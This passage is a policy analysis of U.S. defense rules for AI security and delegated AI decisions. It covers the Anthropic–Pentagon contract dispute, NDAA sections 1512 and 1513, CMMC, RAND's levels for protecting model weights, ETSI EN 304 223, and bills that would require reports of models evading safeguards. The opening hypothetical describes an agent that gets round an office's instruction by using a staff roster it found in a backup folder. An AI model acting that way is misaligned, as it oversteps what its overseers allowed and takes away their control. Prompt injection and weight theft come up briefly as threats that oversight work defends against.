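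But accreditation wouldn't stop an agent from working around a restriction inside the network. Suppose an office tells its agent not to use personnel records, and the agent finds a copy of the staff roster in a backup folder that its account can open. The agent could complete its task with information the office meant to keep from it, without sending anything outside the network or breaking a technical rule. Blocking the folder would be safer than relying on the instruction. But blocking access can't prevent every bad decision, because the agent needs to read the 400 overnight reports to choose 20 of them.

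### Who decides what the AI may be used for

In early 2026, the Defense Department and Anthropic disagreed over whether their contract should restrict the use of Anthropic's models for mass surveillance of U.S. citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic wanted these restrictions, but the department insisted that software it buys for defense must be available for "all lawful purposes", as Vincent reported. The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the two sides went to court.

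The department holds that the government should decide how to use the tools it buys, within the law. Voters can remove a president, and commanders answer to civilian leaders, but a company's executives answer to neither voters nor those leaders. A commander also can't plan an operation around software whose supplier might object halfway through. Under Secretary Emil Michael added that depending on one company's model was a mistake regardless of the dispute.

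Anthropic holds that some legal uses of AI need contractual limits. The case for such limits is strongest where the law has not kept up with the technology. For example, AI could make it practical to combine millions of individually lawful records about citizens before Congress has considered whether the government should do that. On weapons, the main public limit is Directive 3000.09, a Defense Department policy rather than a statute. The department can revise it, so promising to follow its current rules isn't the same as accepting a limit it can't change.

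NSPM-11 strongly favors the department's position. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, materially change, or prevent the use of an AI system that national security staff depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Waivers can last no more than a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

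The ban on unapproved changes would help with a problem in the FedRAMP rules, which let a cloud company replace a model and notify agencies afterward. An agency running a national security system could insist on testing the new model first. The rest of the sentence is harder to apply. It clearly covers a remote switch that lets a supplier turn off a model, but most commercial models are also trained to refuse some requests. If a model refuses to help with a lawful intelligence task, its supplier has arguably prevented that use, even if the contract allows the task. The government could ask for a version that refuses less, but that version might also be more willing to carry out a mistaken or malicious instruction.

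The dispute has changed the department's suppliers more than it has changed the limits. Michael said in September that about 90% of the department's classified work had moved to other companies' models. He also said Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk because the federal appeals court in Washington hadn't blocked one of the two designations. A supplier's limits protect the public only while the government needs that supplier, and the company can change them at any time.

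Neither side's terms would settle most decisions about controlled information. Anthropic's two limits concern surveillance and weapons, while the "all lawful purposes" term permits any use the law doesn't forbid. Under either contract, an agency could deploy the agent that left out the embassy report.

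## Extending existing standards or writing new ones

In the defense act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Defense Department to close some of these gaps by extending its existing security standards to AI, mainly to protect AI systems from theft and tampering. Other parts of the act cover the quality of AI decisions, with later deadlines and vaguer requirements.

### Sections 1512 and 1513

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law that sets defense policy. The fiscal 2026 act became law on December 18, 2025. Section 1512 mainly concerns the AI that the Department of Defense uses, and section 1513 concerns the companies that supply it.

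U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the department 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to put into effect a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity and its "associated governance". The policy must cover prompt injection, tampering, model extraction, malicious code in model files, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its developer's limits on misuse. The department also had to report to Congress by August 31 on how well its current practices work. The report had to assess the AI software that staff use without permission and list any new legal powers the department needs.

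Under U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the department must write a security framework and then require contractors to follow it.

| | Section 1512 | Section 1513 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | A department-wide policy | A framework, then contract requirements |
| Who must follow it | The department | Companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department |
| Main subjects | Attacks on AI, security throughout a system's life, testing and monitoring, staff training | Workforce, supply chain, tampering, theft and accidental exposure, monitoring and incident reports |
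| Starting point | Industry frameworks | NIST's 800 series and CMMC |
| Deadline | June 16, 2026, for the policy and August 31 for the report | June 16, 2026, for a progress update, but none for the framework |

The framework must focus on the most capable AI systems, and its strictest requirements must give them protection "similar to" that of a national security system. A company could therefore have to protect an unclassified commercial model almost as carefully as an agency protects a Secret network. As far as feasible, the department must design these extra requirements for all its software, with some parts that apply only to highly capable AI.

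The department must also weigh the security benefits against how much they would slow AI development. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, contrast this requirement with Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy memo, which includes the line "speed wins". They expect the department to favor speed and urge Congress to check that the department takes the risks seriously.

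Neither section lists autonomous decisions as a required subject. Section 1512 calls for standards on testing and monitoring, but their purpose is to protect systems from "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". Nobody corrupted or manipulated the agent that left out the embassy report. The department could address such failures under "associated governance", but it could comply without doing so.

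### Where Congress did address decisions

Section 1533 comes closer. It creates a team to assess the department's AI models, with standards for performance as well as security. The team must finish its assessment framework by June 2027, and the department must assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress set no minimum level of performance. Congress also defined a major system as one with at least 500 users a year, excluding systems used only for research or testing. The agent that sorts overnight reports for a dozen watch officers would not qualify, no matter how much depends on it.

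WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* notes that Congress didn't tell the department to list prohibited or high-risk uses, which the Biden administration's framework for national security AI had done. For intelligence agencies, section 6603 calls for policies on testing publicly available models that run in classified environments. The tests must cover performance, lawfulness, trustworthiness and other qualities.

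Section 1535 creates a committee of senior officials to prepare the department for much more advanced AI. Its report, due on January 31, 2027, must propose ways to keep "appropriate human decision-making". The committee has no staff or budget of its own, and Congress requires only one meeting every three months.

### What the department has delivered

By early December 2026, there was no public sign of the section 1512 policy, the August report or the section 1513 framework, so contractors couldn't yet prepare for the framework. The department may have delivered some of this privately, because the law requires it to send the report and the progress update to congressional committees but not to publish them.

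The department has also weakened CMMC, the program it is supposed to build on. *AI Supply Chain and Security*, an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, predicted that the department probably wouldn't abandon CMMC and would extend it to AI. On July 13, less than four weeks after the progress update was due, the department suspended CMMC's third-party assessments. The law still names CMMC as a foundation for the AI framework, but the phrase "to the maximum extent feasible" gives the department some room to build on something else.

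### What the fiscal 2027 act adds

By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the next defense act, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. The House version began with subcommittee proposals, summarized in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Three of them bear on AI standards:

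- A program to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department.
- A framework for getting new models authorized and into use quickly.
- An update to the policy on autonomous weapons that would also cover AI that helps people make decisions about using force.

The third proposal would fill part of the gap in Directive 3000.09. It would cover software that can "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force, with requirements for testing, human involvement and rapid retesting. An agent that chooses which reports a weapon's operator reads before selecting a target would probably be covered. ACME and the briefing agent probably wouldn't be, because marking documents and writing route briefings are too remote from the use of force.

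Basumallik and colleagues report that the House committee's version gave the department a year to update its policy and required procedures for identifying the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and stopping the use of force. The Senate committee's version was much more detailed and set firmer minimum requirements. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final act.

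The House Armed Services Committee released a final version of the FY2027 NDAA on December 8 (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). The Senate released a version the same day, and differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The bill isn't law yet, and provisions often change or disappear in the last negotiations, so program offices should check the enacted text before relying on any of the three proposals.

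Section 234 of the December text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), sets up a pilot program on "automated data security posture management" for AI systems. These tools search an organization's systems for sensitive data and check who has access to it. Such a tool might find a staff roster in a backup folder before an AI agent does, but it wouldn't help anyone judge whether the agent used the roster well.

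### The case for extension

Existing standards have people who can enforce them. Agencies have security staff who know SP 800-53, and CMMC has more than 100 assessment companies. An assessor who visits the drone company to check its network could also ask where its coding assistant sends the source code. A new standard would need someone to write the tests, train and accredit the assessors, and set up a way to record the results.

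Supporters of new standards can reply that assessors' experience is mostly with networks and files. An assessor may be able to confirm that a company logs its prompts but not know how to test whether its AI agent is easy to hijack. The department would have to train assessors to test models whether it extended existing standards or wrote new ones.

Another advantage of extending existing standards is that contracts already cite them. The Defense Department's clause passes from contractors to their subcontractors, so a new requirement in SP 800-171 could reach tens of thousands of companies without a new clause. But an extended standard would help only if the department let it take effect, which it didn't do with Revision 3.

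A third argument is that AI is becoming an ordinary part of other software. Suppose an aircraft maintenance program gains a feature that uses a language model to read mechanics' notes. With a separate AI standard, officials would have to decide whether that feature makes the whole program an AI system. If 50 of the new standard's 80 requirements repeated existing ones in different words, the supplier would have to document those 50 twice. Freshfields says that the current "patchwork" of security standards and certifications may already be defense contractors' greatest practical challenge and their greatest source of risk under the False Claims Act. Another standard would add more requirements that contractors could wrongly claim to meet.

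Supporters also expect extending existing standards to be faster than writing new ones, and Congress has tried to speed up the existing process. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes section 1521, which sets mandatory timelines for officials who authorize cloud services. But NIST's AI overlays, the main attempt at extension so far, are still unfinished, which weakens the case that extension is faster.

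### The case for new standards

So far, NIST has adapted SP 800-53 to AI mostly by explaining its existing controls. Supporters of new standards doubt that this will be enough for software that can choose its own next step.

Supporters of extending existing standards reply that NIST can add missing controls to its catalogue. In August 2025, for example, it added three controls and enhancements to make software and its updates more secure. It could also add controls for AI agents, perhaps one that keeps untrusted text away from any model that can send email. That would probably be quicker than writing a new catalogue, but agencies wouldn't have to adopt a new control unless it was also added to a baseline.

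Another complaint is about the timing of checks. A supplier that releases a model every two months could release 18 versions during a three-year authorization. A new standard wouldn't necessarily solve this serious problem, since it could also set a three-year cycle. Agencies could keep the existing controls and test the model whenever it changes.

The case for new standards is stronger for model weights, which need protection before the government has anything to do with them. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a company's newest model in March, when the weights aren't classified or CUI and no government contract for the model exists. In June, the Defense Department installs the same model on a Secret network. Even if the department protects its own copy perfectly, the adversary can use the stolen one to practice attacks.

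Section 1513 goes further than earlier rules because it covers weights, training data and source code. But it applies only to AI systems the department acquires, and it binds companies through their contracts. Its workforce provisions refer to the department's workforce, not the engineers who trained the model.

A supporter of extension could propose that the department refuse to buy a model unless the company protected it properly during training. Many ordinary controls, such as strict limits on who can copy a file, work well for weights. But it is hard to define "properly". SP 800-171 lists 110 requirements for protecting CUI of moderate sensitivity, and a small machine shop has to meet the same ones as a company whose model a foreign government badly wants. SP 800-172 adds protection against such attackers, but it is also written for CUI.

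NSA guidance may be part of the answer. According to WilmerHale, Section 6601 requires the agency's director to write guidance on defending AI from theft and sabotage by foreign governments and to share it with companies. Companies could then start protecting their model weights before they had a government contract, but they would not be required to.

The best argument for a new standard concerns how AI systems behave. Neither the moderate baseline nor sections 1512 and 1513 limit how often the dam assistant may misstate a report. An authorizing official can set a limit, but two officials could choose very different limits for the same assistant, or none. Agencies that differ over a door lock can negotiate because both can consult a written minimum, but no such minimum exists for missed warnings.

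### What CMMC's troubles show

Both sides can use CMMC as evidence. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), the program began with a provision in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2020. It entered contracts in November 2025, almost six years after that act became law, and many contractors still weren't ready. If the AI framework took as long, it would reach contracts in late 2031.

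A supporter of new standards could point out that CMMC extended existing requirements, and that this did not guarantee speed or low cost.

A supporter of extension could point to the program's early history. The first version, released in 2020, added 20 security practices of its own to the 110 requirements for companies with CUI. The department dropped the additions in 2021, when it simplified the program. A new AI standard would invite the same complaints about cost and would start with no trained assessors.

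The second reading fits the evidence better. High compliance costs, one-day checks and too few assessors would still be problems under new requirements. They are reasons to make checks smaller and more frequent, as The Cyber AB proposes for companies that have changed only part of a network. CMMC provides much less evidence about which requirements AI needs, because it has never had requirements written for AI.

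### RAND's security levels for model weights

RAND offered a concrete model for protecting weights in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Sella Nevo and colleagues identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into a data center, and proposed five levels of security. Each level describes the attacker that a company should probably be able to stop:

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
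|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One capable person, several days and $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One specialist, several weeks and $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten specialists, several months and $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state hacking organization on a routine operation | 100 people, a year and $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion |

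Federal standards such as FIPS 199 have an agency start with how much harm a loss would cause, whereas RAND's levels have a company start with who might attack and how hard they would try. RAND's approach suits model weights because a hobbyist might spend a few days trying to steal the same file that a foreign government might spend years trying to steal.

The lower levels are also fairly easy to test. A company that claims level 3 could hire ten specialists, give them several months and $1 million, and see whether they can copy the weights. A failed attempt would be better evidence of security than a completed checklist, though it wouldn't prove that the weights were safe. Nobody could realistically stage a billion-dollar attack to test level 5, so assessors would have to judge the design and test its parts separately.

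RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access to them, and limiting how quickly data can leave. These are mostly stricter versions of familiar controls, which suggests a weights standard needn't replace SP 800-53. NIST or the Defense Department could write the levels as overlays, each listing the controls a company needs against a particular attacker.

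RAND judged in 2024 that companies couldn't yet reach level 5 and would need help from national security agencies. A group of specialists, the SL5 Task Force, has since been working out what that level would involve. Even a basic change, such as isolating a laboratory's model weights from its office network, may slow down the researchers who use them every day. Section 1513 requires the department to take such effects into account.

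The levels would help the department define section 1513's strictest tier. "Similar to" a national security system could mean many things, because those systems range from unclassified military networks to Top Secret ones. The department could require level 4 for any model it plans to run on Secret networks and allow level 3 for a model that only answers questions about travel rules. If a company used the same model for both, that model would need to meet level 4.

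RAND's report is about theft, so its security levels don't cover everything the department needs to know about a supplier. A company could protect its weights from every foreign intelligence service and still train them on poisoned data, or sell a model that often leaves out urgent reports.

### The European baseline standard

ETSI, a European standards organization, has a broader standard, EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. The standard is based on a voluntary code of practice that the British government published in January 2025. ETSI issued it first as a technical specification and then as a European standard.

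The standard has 13 principles, which cover an AI system's design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Each principle contains specific provisions, assigned to the developer, the organization that operates the system or the people who control its data. These assignments would be useful for the dam assistant because the cloud company, the agency and its administrators can each change how the system behaves.

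Several provisions address problems that the American rules handle poorly:

| Problem | Existing American rule | ETSI's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the assistant's standing instructions | FedRAMP's notice may not apply, and the agency relies on its own CM-4 analysis | The developer keeps a log of changes to those instructions |
| The supplier makes a major update | The supplier may notify agencies afterward | The developer treats it as a new model and tests its security again |
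| The assistant's answers slowly get worse | No specific control in the moderate baseline | The operator watches for changes in behavior that could affect security |
| An operator retires a model | General rules on destroying storage media | The standard covers disposal of both data and models |

The first row would have helped with the instruction to keep answers short. An engineer who noticed missing warnings could have found the edit in the log and seen when it was made.

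Under EN 304 223's principle on human responsibility, developers should also design systems so that people can oversee them and understand their output well enough to check it. But ETSI doesn't specify how many urgent reports an agent may miss or which decisions an agency must leave to a person, and it could hardly do so in a general standard that covers everything from shopping assistants to hospital software.

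Much of the rest, including access control, supply chain checks and incident planning, overlaps with SP 800-53. If the Defense Department adopted the whole standard, contractors would face the duplication that supporters of extension fear. Copying only the provisions that have no close American equivalent would make more sense. Section 1512 allows this, since the department's policy must address the use of industry-recognized frameworks.

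### A separate standard for decisions

Neither model is a reason to discard SP 800-53. Theft, tampering and prompt injection are security problems, and agencies can handle most of them with overlays, a few new controls and better testing. Agencies still lack a standard for decisions that people delegate to AI. An agency could leave the security work to its security staff and assign the work on delegated decisions to people who understand the task.

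For the watch officer's agent, the second standard might require the office to:

1. List each decision that the agent makes, such as which 20 reports to forward, and name the person responsible for it.
2. Set the highest acceptable rate of missed urgent reports.
3. Test the agent on old reports that experienced officers have already sorted, and repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change.
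4. Make bad choices reversible, for example by giving the officer a one-line summary of each of the other 380 reports.
5. Keep the agent's inputs and choices long enough to investigate a mistake.

The second and third steps are harder than they look. Suppose the office will accept an agent that misses one urgent report in 1,000. If the agent misses none in a test of *n* urgent reports, the office can be 95% confident that the agent's true miss rate is below about 3/*n*. To reach that confidence for a rate of one in 1,000, the office would need to test the agent on about 3,000 urgent reports with no misses. With only 200 old examples, a perfect score would show, at the same confidence, only that the agent misses fewer than about 15 in 1,000.

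A decision standard would have to address this explicitly. It could let an office with few examples use the agent only where mistakes are easy to reverse, or require an officer to skim everything until there is more evidence. The summaries in step 4 take the officer perhaps half an hour a night, which may be better than another year of testing.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) contains many of these elements. The bill was introduced on June 2 and sent to the Senate Armed Services Committee. It would require the department to designate some AI uses as "high-consequence", including support for lethal targeting, autonomous weapons and some cyber operations. Before the department deployed a system for one of these uses, an under secretary, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs or someone more senior would have to confirm in writing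 that it met minimum requirements. These include realistic testing, a legal review, a way for operators to override the system, and logs good enough for an investigation.

The department would have to document each system's "decision sets" and known failure modes. It would also have to notify Congress at least 15 days before first deploying a category of high-consequence AI, or within 48 hours after deployment in extraordinary circumstances. The notice would identify the people accountable for the system.

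The agent that missed the embassy report wouldn't automatically qualify, because choosing reports for a watch officer isn't on the list of required categories. The secretary could add it as a use that risks "strategic surprise" or major mission failure. Approval at such a high level also wouldn't work for thousands of office agents, because an under secretary who had to approve 500 of them would have little time to examine each one. The department could keep the bill's minimum requirements and let less senior officials approve agents whose mistakes would do less harm and be easier to reverse.

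### The October bill on frontier models

Another Senate bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, covers suppliers rather than uses. Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks proposed it in October 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. It would apply mainly to companies with Defense Department AI deals worth $100 million or more. The department would have 180 days to write the reporting rules.

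Companies would have to tell the department who can access their weights, what security measures they use and whether anyone has stolen or sabotaged a model. They would also report times when a model evaded safeguards or took autonomous actions that nobody had asked for. The deadlines would vary:

| What the company does | When |
|---|---|
| Certifies that its information is still accurate and complete | At least every 90 days |
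| Reports a national security incident, such as theft of weights | Within 72 hours of discovering it |
| Reports a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior | Within seven days of discovering that it is material |

This would improve on existing rules because the department would learn about risks to a supplier's own weights, which aren't CUI, and about a model's behavior as well as attacks on it. Banks told Vincent that the reports would give the Pentagon the visibility it needs to stop insider threats. Gillibrand said the department was moving toward deploying very powerful AI without "commonsense guardrails".

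But the bill makes reporting mandatory and the guidance voluntary, so a company that accurately reported weak protection would have met its duty to report. The department could then refuse to buy from it, but officials would still need a standard to decide how much protection is enough. RAND's levels could serve as that standard, and companies could state in each report which level they had reached and how they had tested it.

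The seven-day deadline also depends on the company noticing the behavior and deciding that it matters. A deadline that began only after detection might have done little to shorten Anthropic's two-month delay over the false police tip.

The $100 million threshold keeps small companies out of an expensive reporting system. It suits a bill about frontier models, since the four contracts the department announced with frontier model developers in 2025 were worth up to $200 million each. But it would miss a small company that buys access to one of those models and builds an agent around it for $3 million. That company may decide which files the agent can open and whether it can send email, and those decisions can matter more than the model.

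Even with both bills and a full set of overlays, some failures would not clearly belong to either kind of standard. If the agent left out the embassy report, the cause could be planted text, which the security staff would handle as a prompt injection, or a misjudgment, which the watch office would handle as a bad decision. The ordinary logs might look identical in both cases, and each group could assume the problem belonged to the other. One official should therefore have to accept both risks before the agent runs. The authorizing official is the obvious choice, but would need advice from someone who knows what an urgent report looks like.
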